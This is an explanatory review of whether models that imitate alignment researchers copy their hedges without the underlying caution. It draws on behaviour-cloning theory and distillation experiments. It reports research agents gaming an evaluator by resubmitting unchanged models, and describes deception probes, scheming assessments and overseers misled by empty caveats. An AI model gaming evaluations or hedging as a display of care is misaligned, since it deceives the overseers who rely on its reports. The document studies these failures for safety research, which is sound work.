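# Hedging without caution in models that imitate careful researchers

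## What is a hedge for, and what would it mean to imitate a careful researcher?

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and few people work on it. One proposal for speeding it up is to train a language model to imitate these researchers, so that it writes what they would have written about a new problem. Careful researchers often hedge, which means they use wording such as "may", "preliminary" or "more evidence is needed" to lower their commitment to a claim. A model that imitates them will probably hedge too, but it is much less certain to weigh evidence as they do, or to act on its conclusions.

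Suppose a researcher builds a probe, a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input, to detect deceptive answers, meaning those the model gives despite having better information. She fits the probe to a single model, where it catches most of the deceptive answers in her test set, and she describes the result in her write-up as "preliminary, needs replication". Her lab wants to use the probe as a monitor, but she doesn't recommend it until she has tested it on a second model.

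The researcher judges that a result from one model is weak evidence, since the probe may have picked up some quirk of that model. She uses a hedge to tell other people about this judgement. She also acts on it by running another test and recommending nothing in the meantime. Caution consists of the judgement and the action together, and a hedge is at most a sign of it.

In a good researcher, doubt, written caveats and cautious action go together, but each can easily occur without the others, so one is not enough to infer the rest. A researcher may think the evidence for a probe is weak, but a co-author cuts her caveat to save space and a deadline pushes her into recommending the probe anyway. Her doubt then shows in neither the paper nor her work in the lab. A colleague with the same result may write "preliminary" because papers in the field tend to end that way, never ask how a second model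 might differ, and recommend the probe the same afternoon. A third researcher may find the first result wholly convincing and write so without qualification, but still wait for a second because the lab has a rule against monitors that have passed on fewer than two models.

The colleague's "preliminary" is an example of stylistic hedging, which means hedging because the genre or the imitated author does, regardless of how strong the evidence is. With calibrated restraint, a researcher instead hedges more and acts more cautiously when the evidence is weaker, and does less of both when it is stronger. Both adjustments are equally important. Once the probe has worked on several quite different models, the careful researcher drops "preliminary" and recommends the probe, because keeping the word would no longer reflect the evidence.

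### What a reader learns from a hedge

A hedge is useful to a reader who hasn't gone through the data. For example, the word "preliminary" should help the head of a lab decide whether to pay for a replication. How much it helps depends on the hedge's likelihood ratio, which is the share of weakly supported claims that the writer hedges divided by the share of strongly supported claims that the writer hedges.

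likelihood ratio = P(hedge | weak evidence) / P(hedge | strong evidence)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the careful researcher hedges 80 of every 100 weakly supported claims and 20 of every 100 strongly supported ones, a ratio of 4. If half of all the claims reaching the head of the lab have weak support, a hedge from her moves the odds that a claim is weak from 1:1 to 4:1, or an 80% chance. If she doesn't hedge, the chance falls to 20%. Her colleague hedges 90 of every 100 claims in both groups, a ratio of 1, so the chance stays at 50% whether or not he hedges. He also hedges far more than she does, so counting hedges is a poor way to measure care.

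Calibration, a separate property, is the agreement between stated confidence and how often the claims turn out true. About 70% of the claims that a calibrated writer gives a 70% chance should hold. Words like "preliminary" do not state a number, so anyone checking their calibration must first determine what confidence readers take them to convey. A calibrated hedge can also be uninformative. If 60% of single-model probe results replicate, an imitator that writes "about 60% likely to replicate" under every one is perfectly calibrated, but its readers still cannot tell the good probes from the bad.

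### Learning from a demonstrator

Imitation learning trains a system on examples of somebody doing a task, where other methods train it on a score for doing the task well. The person who supplies the examples is the demonstrator, and the model that comes out is the imitator. The simplest version is behaviour cloning. The developer collects pairs of a situation *x* and the output *y* that the demonstrator produced in it, then adjusts the model's parameters θ to make the recorded outputs as probable as possible:

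maximise Σ log p<sub>θ</sub>(y | x)

Ordinary language-model training already teaches a model to imitate people's writing, one word at a time. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) explains that a model trained to predict the next word of human text learns to imitate how a human would continue it, and because the text comes from all sorts of people, it learns to imitate any of them. Further training on one researcher's writings, known as fine-tuning, narrows the imitation to that researcher.

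In the probe example, *x* might be a description of the experiment and *y* the finished write-up. Training then raises the probability of "preliminary, needs replication" after descriptions of that kind. The researcher's judgement affects training only through the words it led her to write, and the imitator cannot observe or infer some of what she knew when she wrote them. Her conduct is even harder to imitate from a paper, because the text does not record the recommendations she did not make.

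### Why imitate alignment researchers?

The case for automating alignment research is mostly about speed. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith argues that if AI systems start doing the work of making AI more capable while safety work still depends on slow and scarce humans, the humans will not have enough time. OpenAI's former Superalignment team set out in 2023 to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", a phrase quoted in Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* Imitating human researchers is one possible method, and people have proposed several versions of it.

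The most modest proposal for imitating a researcher is to collect everything they have written, fine-tune the best available model on it, and repeat when a better model comes out. Its advocates want something like an on-call consultant who can say how a proposed safety measure might fail. A more ambitious version would run thousands of simulated researchers in parallel and have them generate ideas, criticise their own work and pass the promising part on to humans. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggests asking a model that predicts the world for the most useful human outputs it can predict, with "the results of humans doing AI safety research" as the standard example. The paper favours human outputs because a model asked to predict another AI system may reproduce that system's faults.

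*Preparing for AI-assisted alignment research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes easing the shortage of data by having researchers record their work through document histories, screen recordings, meetings and spoken commentary, since finished papers reveal little of the step-by-step process. One researcher who had tried working aloud said it took 10 to 20% more time. These records would make a real difference for caution, because a document history could show the researcher drafting a recommendation of the probe, deleting it, and coming back to it after the second test, which the published paper leaves out.

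These proposals rest on the hope that an imitator does only what the person it imitates would do. According to the Forum post, systems that try to "do things a human would do" should be less prone to gaming and deception than systems that maximise a reward. Another post, *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment*, argues that developers could speed up a faithful simulation of a human and trust it as an alignment researcher. The most developed argument comes from Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people with such control would accept humanity's extinction. An imitator that did both would be easy to tell apart from a person, whereas training pushes it towards being indistinguishable from one.

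That reasoning doesn't apply well to caution. It works because the behaviour that Cohen and Hutter want to exclude is so unlike anything people do. A misplaced "preliminary" resembles ordinary human behaviour, as the colleague with the probe shows, so an imitator could misjudge many results before anyone noticed that it was a poor copy.

*Imitation learning considered unsafe?* gives a better reason for optimism, though it is about a danger. It claims that a flexible model with a reasonable preference for simple solutions, if trained on human decisions, should presumably end up with a good approximation of the process that produces those decisions. The post presents this as a danger because the process includes planning, but if the claim is right, the same training could recover the weighing of evidence along with the hedges. The claim is uncertain, however, as "presumably" indicates, and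 it concerns decisions, of which finished papers contain rather few.

Critics of imitation also point out that useful research is, almost by definition, work the demonstrator has not written yet. The imitator must therefore go beyond its training data to unfamiliar problems, where caution is most needed and the recorded examples give the least guidance. One proposed remedy is to occasionally ask the real researcher the same question and compare the answers.

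### What overseers stand to lose

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a programme in which AI agents and humans produce safety research that somebody then combines into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). They argue that this assessment can be convincing but badly wrong even if no agent sabotages anything. Individual studies may contain errors that reviewers miss. Even if every study is correct up to its stated uncertainty, the overall assessment can still be wrong because the studies' uncertainties depend on one another. For example, ten papers that each suggest the next model is safe can look like stronger evidence than they are if nobody notices that all ten rest on the same assumption.

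Studies state much of their uncertainty through hedges. If someone is combining the findings of ten papers, and an imitator has attached "preliminary" to all of them as a matter of style, the word can't help that person find the one paper that tested a single model. Ten copies of one imitator also don't provide ten independent opinions about the evidence, because they share their training and whatever hedging habits it produced.

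An overseer may well read a model's hedges as a sign of care and check the hedged report less closely, because people who volunteer the limits of a result have usually gone looking for them. This is an inference, since Bowkis and colleagues did not test how reviewers respond to hedges. But they do argue that training on human approval leaves mainly the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch, and a well-phrased caveat that hides a missing judgement seems to be one of those errors. A pure imitator escapes that pressure, at least until someone tunes it on reviewers' ratings. Overseers might instead find the hedges empty and start skipping all of them, including the ones that carry a warning. In most sciences later work would expose either mistake, but in alignment, as Bowkis and colleagues stress, developers may deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the error.

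### Automated alignment research in 2026

The automated alignment researchers that Anthropic presented in August 2026 work on another principle. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set agents running on the model Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known failures in smaller models, among them deception and sycophancy (caving in to a user's mistaken belief). Five agents work on a failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each reads a survey of earlier work and a shared leaderboard, proposes a training method, trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and sends it to a separate evaluator. On each benchmark the evaluator computes the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved,

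(score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline),

and the agents try to raise the geometric mean of these shares across three to five benchmarks. A method that leaves any one benchmark at its baseline scores zero.

Nothing in this loop requires an agent to resemble a researcher. Human ideas were used only for comparison. Twenty-eight experienced researchers supplied ideas for seven failures, and on all seven the best agent method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues decline to call this a direct comparison, and they give reasons a reader can check: the humans could not revise their ideas, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. In a further test, 30 runs that started from a human idea did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

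Much of the caution in this design comes from the rules imposed on the agents. An agent must describe its method in a short paper before it sees any result, and the system then freezes the text. A monitor compares the paper with the code. The evaluator keeps one benchmark hidden and rejects methods that clearly damage general ability. Like the lab's two-model rule, these rules enforce careful conduct whether or not the agent judges its evidence to be weak. They are needed because Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of those, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, whereas a careful researcher repeats a measurement to find out how noisy it is.

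*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the first version of the paper, described the agents as improving safety "while preserving general capability". The later version drops "Reliably" from the title and adds "Well-characterized", and its abstract says "largely preserving". Whatever prompted the change, the data fit the weaker phrase better. With the winning methods, scores on an instruction-following benchmark fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them, though every drop lay within its confidence interval. An imitator trained on the later abstract would see the word "largely", but to learn why the word was needed, it would have to connect it with a chart in the appendix.

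Methods that optimise scores need behaviour that can be scored. One of the ten failures is "concealing uncertainty", answering confidently instead of signalling ignorance. The best method achieved 39% of the possible improvement on it, against 82% for deception. Its benchmarks include questions with known answers, but there is no known answer to how much one successful probe should influence a lab. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to what public benchmarks or automated audits can measure. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) separates running experiments and adjusting particular models from conceptual research, which relies largely on judgement to work out what to aim for and how to measure it.

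A pure imitator is thus one design among several, and it is most appealing in conceptual research, where there is no metric to improve. Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating a piece of research directly from evaluating the process that produced it. Trust in an imitator's report rests mainly on the second kind of evaluation, on the grounds that a careful researcher would have written the same thing. If the imitator has copied the researcher's phrasing without the judgement, those grounds no longer hold, and conceptual research is also where the output is hardest to check directly.

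No published study appears to have trained a model to imitate alignment researchers and tested its caution. One close project is GPT-EA-Forum-v1, a model built to write like the Effective Altruism Forum. A user called JoyOptimizer announced it on the forum and asked readers for prompts to try on it. In the closest research, *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gathered 3,422 papers by 217 AI researchers. They gave models each researcher's earlier work and asked for the reasoning behind papers on that researcher's newest topic, where copied phrases and methods should help less.

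The training experiments used two models of about 8 billion parameters. Training a separate version for each researcher changed little. Training one shared model on everybody, with a profile to identify each author, made its wording more like the real papers but its reasoning less like them. With Llama 3.1, a measure of word overlap rose from 22.1 to 28.0, while the rated match with the author's habits of logic fell from 3.00 to 2.72 on a five-point scale. With Qwen 3, the overlap rose from 23.1 to 27.2 and the match fell from 3.44 to 2.59. Another language model supplied those ratings, which is a reason for some caution. Human raters assessed larger models that had the earlier papers in their prompts, and found a successful transfer of the researcher's thinking in 2% of GPT-5.1's outputs and in none from the largest Qwen 3 model.

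One would expect this pattern if style is easier to copy than judgement. But Gu and colleagues used the introductions of papers, where authors mostly motivate an idea, and did not measure hedging or caution. The evidence on whether an imitator would hold back the probe is therefore indirect. It comes from models trained on other experts and from tests of how language models in general hedge and act.

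## Why might an imitator learn the hedge without the judgement behind it?

Behaviour cloning scores a model only on the words a researcher wrote. If the description of an experiment leaves out something she used to decide when to hedge, a model can match the frequency of her hedges exactly and still attach them to the wrong findings. More data and better optimisation do not prevent this, because a model that hedges this way gets the best score among models given only the description.

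### Averaging over what the imitator cannot see

Suppose a researcher has written up many findings whose descriptions *x* look alike, and that she called 55% of them "preliminary". For these findings, the behaviour-cloning objective is highest when the model also gives "preliminary" a probability of 55%. A model that was certain of the word every time would score very badly on the 45% of cases where she left it out. Given enough data and a flexible enough model, training therefore leads the model to write each *y* after each *x* as often as she did.

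But she did not decide on the basis of *x* alone. She had watched the training runs, and she remembered one that failed and that nobody put in the description. This is hidden information, *h*, which the demonstrator had when she wrote and which the imitator can neither see nor work out. Her choice depended on both *x* and *h*, so the frequencies that the imitator learns are averages over *h*:

p(y | x) = Σ<sub>h</sub> p(y | x, h) p(h | x)

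In his 2021 post *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, Leo Gao writes this identity as P(x) = Σ P(x | h) P(h), where *x* is whatever the demonstrator produced. Sampling from the left-hand side produces the same texts, equally often, as picking a value of *h* at random, in proportion to how common it is, and then writing what the demonstrator would have written after observing it. Gao concludes that an ideal imitator, whatever it computes internally, behaves as though it had guessed the missing facts and then written with the confidence of someone who had seen them.

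Gao's own example is a person with plenty of common sense, who rarely needs to ask about everyday matters. A model that imitates this person but has less common sense learns to ask just as rarely, and fills the gaps with guesses. Gao took the invented facts in GPT-3's output to be a case of this. Developers could try to put everything the human knows into the input, but Gao considers this impractical because so much of that knowledge is implicit, and the model gives no sign when they forget something.

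In an invented example, a researcher hedges 90% of her weak findings and 20% of her strong ones. Half of her findings are weak, so she hedges 55% overall. An imitator that cannot see how strong a finding is can learn only this average rate, so it hedges 55% of weak and strong findings alike. Counting hedges would show no difference between the two, but the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely a hedge is on a weak finding as on a strong one, has fallen from 4.5 to 1.

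Partial information helps less than one might expect. Suppose researchers hedge 90% of weak findings and 20% of strong ones, and the description contains a cue, such as the number of models tested, that correctly indicates the strength of the evidence 70% of the time. When the cue indicates weak evidence, the best imitator hedges 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 20% = 69% of the time. When it indicates strong evidence, the imitator hedges 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 20% = 41% of the time. Since the cue is right for only 70% of weak findings, the imitator hedges 0.7 × 69% + 0.3 × 41% = 60.6% of them. The corresponding figure for strong findings is 49.4%.

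| Writer | Weak findings hedged | Strong findings hedged | Overall | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a hedged finding is weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 90% | 20% | 55% | 4.5 | 82% |
| Imitator, strength hidden | 55% | 55% | 55% | 1 | 50% |
| Imitator, 70% cue | 60.6% | 49.4% | 55% | 1.23 | 55% |

The imitator's hedge is a worse guide than the cue it came from, since a reader who looked up the number of models tested would be right 70% of the time. Sampling causes part of this loss. If developers set the model to always write its most likely option, the imitator with the cue hedges exactly when the cue suggests weakness, which raises the ratio to 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. The imitator without a cue then hedges everything, because 55% is more than half.

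### Knowing more and knowing less

In these examples the researcher knows more than the imitator, but Gao points out that the imitator can also know more than the researcher. Suppose the researcher called a probe result "preliminary" two years ago, and ten groups have replicated it since. A model trained on those ten replication papers will still write "preliminary" if it imitates her faithfully. Gao thinks this error is generally less dangerous, though it can mislead people about the model's capabilities. The same report may be too confident about an experiment the model never observed and too hesitant about a literature it knows better than the researcher does.

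An imitator may fail to learn the judgement even when it has the same information as the researcher. Gao imagines a human and a model that receive identical inputs and can use a calculator for a small penalty. If the model is worse at mental arithmetic, it should use the calculator more often, but it copies the human's rate, so it uses the calculator too rarely. Similarly, a researcher and a model may both have a table of results in which two columns cannot both be right. The researcher may notice this at a glance and hedge. If the model can't detect such contradictions, its hedges won't depend on whether one is present.

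Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, observe that imitation learning has become the dominant way of understanding how language models train, so similar failures familiar from robotics and games are relevant here. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove that a student who copies a better-informed teacher learns the average of what the teacher does across situations the student cannot tell apart. They call the difference between the teacher's behaviour and this average the imitation gap.

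One of their examples has four doors. The first gives a reward of 1 but needs a fixed code, which an agent can learn by trial and error. The other three open without a code. One of them gives a reward of 2, the other two each give a penalty of 2, and the rewarding door changes from round to round. The teacher knows which door has the reward and always opens it. A student without that knowledge learns to open one of the three doors at random, and loses two thirds of a point per round on average. It would do much better to learn the code, but the teacher never uses the first door, so her demonstrations don't include the code.

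A researcher who knows from earlier work that a probe is sound does not test it again. An imitator without that knowledge ought to test it, but the researcher's records contain no such test for it to copy. For caution, this is perhaps the most worrying result of the averaging. Weihs and colleagues propose that a model imitate its teacher only where it could in principle reproduce the teacher's choice, and learn from rewards elsewhere.

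Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, measured something close to this mechanism in language models. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model 100 maths problems and counted ten epistemic markers, such as "wait", "perhaps" and "maybe", in its working. The model used an average of 182.5 markers per response without help and 8.8 when it was shown a full solution. Fine-tuning the same model on 800 correct responses written with the solution lowered its score on a competition exam from 54.79 to 20.21, while fine-tuning on 800 correct responses written without help lowered it only to 51.04. The fine-tuned model had learned a confident manner that made sense only for a writer who already had the answer. The responses written with the solution were also about a sixth as long, which may account for part of the drop, but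 penalising the markers directly during training also lowered performance, though by less. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of this kind of training, reports that giving the same extra information to the teacher, the model being imitated, harmed models that reason at length before answering, by up to 17%, and helped models that do not.

### How one guess spreads through a report

A report contains many sentences that depend on the strength of the evidence, and a model writes them one after another. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) use a small puzzle to show what can go wrong. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is opens the right box every time. A model learns from records of which box she opened and what she found, but not of what she knew beforehand.

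When the model has to choose a box itself, it picks each one half the time, as the averaging formula implies. The new trouble comes after the choice. In the records, every box that the expert opened contained the prize, so once the model has opened box 1 it predicts the prize with certainty, although the true chance is still one half. It has treated its own arbitrary choice as if it came from somebody who knew. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention, written do(a), which tells the model nothing about where the prize was to begin with:

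P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ), where θ is the position of the prize.

A language model uses everything it has written so far to choose the next word, so it could make the same error within a research report. This is an inference from the puzzle, and the invented figures can illustrate it. Suppose the imitator that has no information about a finding's strength happens to leave the hedge out of the abstract. Only 11% of the researcher's own unhedged findings are weak, so the imitator will write the discussion and the recommendation as she would for a finding that is 89% likely to be strong, when the real chance is 50%. If it happens to open with a hedge, it will write the rest of the report as if the finding were 82% likely to be weak.

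Either report would look coherent. In the hedged version, the abstract calls the result preliminary, the discussion explains its limits and the recommendation is to replicate it first. All of this would follow from a single random choice in the abstract, but readers usually take such consistency as a sign that the whole text reflects one considered judgement.

New evidence may not correct the error. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) studied tasks in which the hidden facts gradually become visible, so that a learner could in principle catch up with the expert. Methods that learn only from the expert's recordings, such as behaviour cloning, often "latched", which means they kept repeating their own earlier actions. On several simulated control tasks, these methods performed worse with access to the history than without it.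 Methods that practise on their own actions during training learned to recover. A research assistant that latches might call a probe preliminary in March and still call it preliminary in June, after three successful replications, mainly because its notes already used the word so often.

### Copying the part that is within reach

An imitator may have all the information it needs and still be unable to do what the demonstrator does. Paul Christiano describes such a case in *Against mimicry*. A robot learns to stack blocks from a human, who takes about 3 seconds and succeeds in 95% of attempts. In the other 5%, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can also stack the blocks, but it needs 10 seconds. It can easily make the pile collapse almost exactly as the human does.

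By many natural definitions, the robot imitates the human best by failing every time. A collapse matches something the human does one time in twenty. The human never takes ten seconds to succeed, so a ten-second success doesn't count as a match, and anyone trying to tell the two apart would immediately recognise the robot by it. The robot's owner would presumably still prefer the slow success.

Christiano does not discuss hedges, so applying his example to them is an inference. Before a careful researcher writes "preliminary", she may have spent an afternoon rerunning the analysis with different random seeds and found that the result varied. A model that only produces text can't rerun the analysis, and one that can run code may still be poor at choosing which reruns would matter. Both can easily write "preliminary", so training can make their wording similar to hers long before it makes their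 checking similar, if it ever does.

When a model has not seen the raw data, the most useful sentence in its report could be "I have not seen the raw data and cannot tell whether this result is sound". The researcher it imitates never wrote that sentence, because she had seen the raw data, so a faithful imitation of her papers gives it almost no probability.

The comparison with the robot is limited because the robot's slowness is fixed, while language models improve from one generation to the next and AI agents now run experiments of their own. The comparison doesn't apply where a model can do the checks and its training data record them, because the model could then match all of the researcher's behaviour. It still applies to the many checks that a finished paper leaves out.

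Christiano also considers the objection that the human has inputs the machine lacks. He does not think it too serious, since the machine can predict the human from the inputs it does have. That is reasonable for ruling out catastrophes, but a hedge has to vary with the evidence, and a machine that lacks some of the evidence averages out that variation.

### Whose doubt does a copied hedge express?

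The researcher writes "preliminary" because she doubts her evidence, whereas an imitator writes it because it predicts that she would. The model's own claims may also be doubtful, for instance because its training data included little about probes, but nothing in the cloning objective connects the word to those reasons for doubt.

The difference is easiest to see in hedges that refer to the writer. When a careful researcher writes "To our knowledge, nobody has tested this", she means that she searched the literature but may have missed something. An imitator can produce the phrase without having searched, because it usually comes before a claim of novelty. "We did not have time to test a second model" is an even stranger thing for an imitator to write, because the researcher's lack of time may have no equivalent in its own situation.

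An imitator's uncertainty about a researcher's wording doesn't appear in the text it writes. If it gives "preliminary" a probability of 55%, it is about as unsure as it could be whether the researcher would use the word. Yet each report either calls the finding "preliminary" or states it without a hedge, and only someone who ran the imitator many times on the same finding would notice the split. The imitator is perfectly calibrated as a forecaster of the researcher's words, but its readers want to know about the finding.

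Zhou (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, inserted 50 epistemic markers, such as "I'm sure it's" and "I think it's", into questions for language models. Expressions of high certainty lowered accuracy by 7% compared with expressions of low certainty, though one would expect the reverse if the models took confidence as a sign of knowledge. Zhou suggests that the models may have been mimicking how people use the phrases. A popular training dataset gave a possible reason for the result, since on question-and-answer websites markers of uncertainty tended to appear in answers and markers of certainty in questions. The markers were in the prompts, not the models' answers, and the models are several generations old, so the study illustrates how models might pick up such phrases from usage but doesn't show how current systems come to hedge.

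### Could a better imitator recover the judgement?

One could reply that the best way to predict a careful researcher is to understand her. In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, David Krueger likewise expected training on human decisions to recover roughly the process behind them. Cohen and Hutter reject the danger he saw in this, but their argument gives more reason to think an imitator would learn the judgement. They argue that a predictor has to account for all of its data, and that if a slightly different explanation would fit better, an advanced learner will probably find it. By the same reasoning, an imitator should eventually replace "she hedges about half the time" with "she hedges when she has tested only one model", because the second rule predicts her better.

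It is also plausible that a model can learn the judgement from text alone. Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that although language models never observe the internal states of the people who wrote their training data, they can infer what the writer of a passage probably believes and wants, and use that inference to continue the passage. He surveys evidence that even the error-prone models of the time did this to some extent. Expressing doubt can also help a model correct itself when it reasons in writing. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that models corrected themselves less often after being fine-tuned on 800 of their own correct solutions, all written without any expression of doubt. Learning to write words like "wait" seems to be part of how such models learn to check their work.

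These are good reasons to expect imitators to acquire some of the judgement, and the 90/20 example allows a rough estimate of how strongly training favours it. Encoding whether the researcher hedged takes about 0.99 bits per finding if a model uses only her overall rate of hedging, and about 0.60 if it uses the strength of the evidence, a saving of 0.4 bits. With the 70% cue, the saving shrinks to 0.06 bits. Training counts every word of a paper, and most of the words depend on subject, vocabulary and the conventions of the genre. Learning when she hedges therefore improves the model's predictions only very slightly overall, so one would expect a model to sound like her well before it hedges in the right places. This fits the results of Gu and colleagues, who trained models on researchers' papers and found that the models' wording moved closer to the originals while their rated reasoning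 moved further away.

Whether an imitator learns the judgement behind a hedge depends largely on what developers include in its input. Ortega and colleagues note that self-delusion becomes a minor problem when the observations are rich enough to implicitly reveal the hidden facts. For research, this would mean giving the model the logs, raw results and failed runs along with the summary. The model must also be capable enough to see what they imply, or it can still learn the hedge without the judgement.

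Even with rich input, an imitator can learn the wrong rule if the data lack variety. Suppose the researcher's weak findings all appeared in workshop papers and her strong ones in journals. "Hedge in workshop papers" then fits her record as well as "hedge weak evidence", and Cohen and Hutter's argument gives no reason to prefer the second, because neither explains the data better. The difference would appear if somebody asked the model to write up a weak finding for a journal. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* points out that extra information can even make an imitator worse, because behaviour cloning ignores what causes what. For example, the researcher might add the heading "Limitations" to a draft because she doubts the result. A model can instead learn to hedge because the heading is there, and will then hedge everything in a lab whose template always includes it.

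Even an imitator with rich input, ample ability and varied data would learn the researcher's judgement as it was, including her mistakes. Gao expects miscalibration to persist in superhuman imitators for this reason. A model that is better at statistics than the researcher would still reproduce the confidence she drew from a faulty test. The imitator would also learn the other causes of her wording, so if she adds caveats to placate reviewers, or cuts them to meet a page limit, an accurate imitator would do the same. Cohen and Hutter's argument does not rule this out, because people behave like this all the time. Krueger also argues that one should not expect the learned process to be exactly right, and an approximation could agree with her on familiar experiments but differ on new ones.

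A more direct remedy is to change the demonstrations. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) hid some of the task information from human experts demonstrating robotic manipulation and videogames. The experts had to explore, and models that imitated them did significantly better on unfamiliar tasks. Weihs and colleagues likewise found that students learned more from teachers whose view of the task was closer to their own. For research reports, one could ask researchers to assess experiments they did not run, using only the files the model will receive. They would then hedge because of gaps in those files, and their demonstrations would show what a careful person does about a gap, such as asking for the raw data before recommending anything. Nobody appears to have tried this with hedging. It would also correct the mismatch in only one direction, because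 a researcher cannot take account of the thousands of papers that only the model has read.

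## What happens when models are trained on an expert's outputs?

Most experiments on imitating an expert use another language model as the expert, because it can produce millions of words on request. If style is easier to learn than judgement, a student model trained on those words should sound like the expert before it has the expert's knowledge. Early experiments found roughly this pattern. Later ones found that students can learn much more than style, though they often apply what they learn in the wrong places.

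### Sounding like ChatGPT

In 2023 many developers were fine-tuning small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some claimed to have nearly matched ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens (word fragments) of ChatGPT conversations and answers, much of which users had posted online. About 70 crowdworkers compared the models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

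Style and knowledge moved in opposite directions when measured separately. The last row of the table gives the 13-billion-parameter model's scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. In the other rows, the ChatGPT scores come from a second ChatGPT answer to the same prompt.

| Measure | Before imitation | After imitation | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
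| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answers | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |
| Score on factual questions | 20 | 15 | 31 |

The tone took little data to imitate and had already reached 99% after 20 million tokens. In one example, an imitator explained how one machine-learning algorithm improves on another. Its answer had the same structure as ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list and a summary, but the content was completely wrong. Crowdworkers without specialist knowledge or much time could easily miss such errors, and GPT-4 showed the same trends when used as the judge.

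Narrower training worked better. After fine-tuning on 6,000 synthetic examples that resembled Natural Questions, the same 13-billion-parameter model scored 27. Using a larger base model also helped far more than adding imitation data. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to use what it already knows, and they cited Gao's argument that copying a better-informed expert teaches a model to guess.

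*A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues, 2024) compared models' next-word probabilities before and after training on example answers. With LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, the probabilities changed mostly in the first 5% of each sentence. After that, the model continued much as it would have without the training. Many hedges, such as "It is possible that" or "Our results suggest", come at the start of a sentence. LoRA may therefore be good at adding hedges while barely changing the claims that follow, though the paper did not test hedges.

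### Better answers, misplaced effort

The student models of 2023 were weak, but stronger ones have since learned more than style from imitation. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, studied six models trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a large open model that reasons at length before it answers. They compared each student with an instruction-tuned model of the same family and size that had no such training. Across six reasoning tasks, the students averaged 90.0% accuracy and the comparison models 85.7%, and the student did better in all six pairs.

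The style itself may sometimes help. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports that a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs used logical connectives and human-sounding expressions much as its teacher did, and suggests that this way of reasoning is probably more effective.

Hu and colleagues also correlated the length of a model's reasoning on each problem with the time people needed to solve it. The correlation was 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.53 for the comparison models and only 0.34 for the students. Overall, the students wrote reasoning of about the same lengths as their teacher, but they did not write more on the problems where the teacher did. Relative to their accuracy, the students used about 2.44 times as much text as the comparison models, on both easy and hard tasks.

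An imitator that hedges as often as the researcher, but on the wrong findings, would make the same kind of error. The comparison is loose, because length and response time are crude measures of effort and difficulty, respectively. Still, these students got better at answering but worse at judging which problems needed more work, so higher accuracy does not show that an imitator has learned where to be careful.

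*Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) found a similar split in much smaller student models that summarised text. One teacher wrote far better summaries than another, scoring 88.6 against 68.8 on a checklist. Its students also wrote better summaries, but they were no more faithful to the source text. The better writer's student scored 73.1 for faithfulness and the other's scored 77.8, a difference that could be due to chance.

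### What does a model say when it doesn't know?

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) give the most useful account of when expressions of doubt transfer in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They hypothesized that when a fine-tuned model is asked about a subject it learned nothing about during its original training, it gives the kinds of answers that its fine-tuning data paired with other unfamiliar questions.

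When a training question is familiar, the model already associates it with the right answer, and fine-tuning can build on that. When it is unfamiliar, nothing in the question points the model to the answer. The model can still reduce its training error by learning which answers tend to accompany such questions. Its best guess is the single distribution of answers *P* with the lowest total error over the unfamiliar examples:

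P<sub>unf</sub> = argmin<sub>P</sub> Σ<sub>i ∈ unfamiliar</sub> L(P, s<sub>i</sub>)

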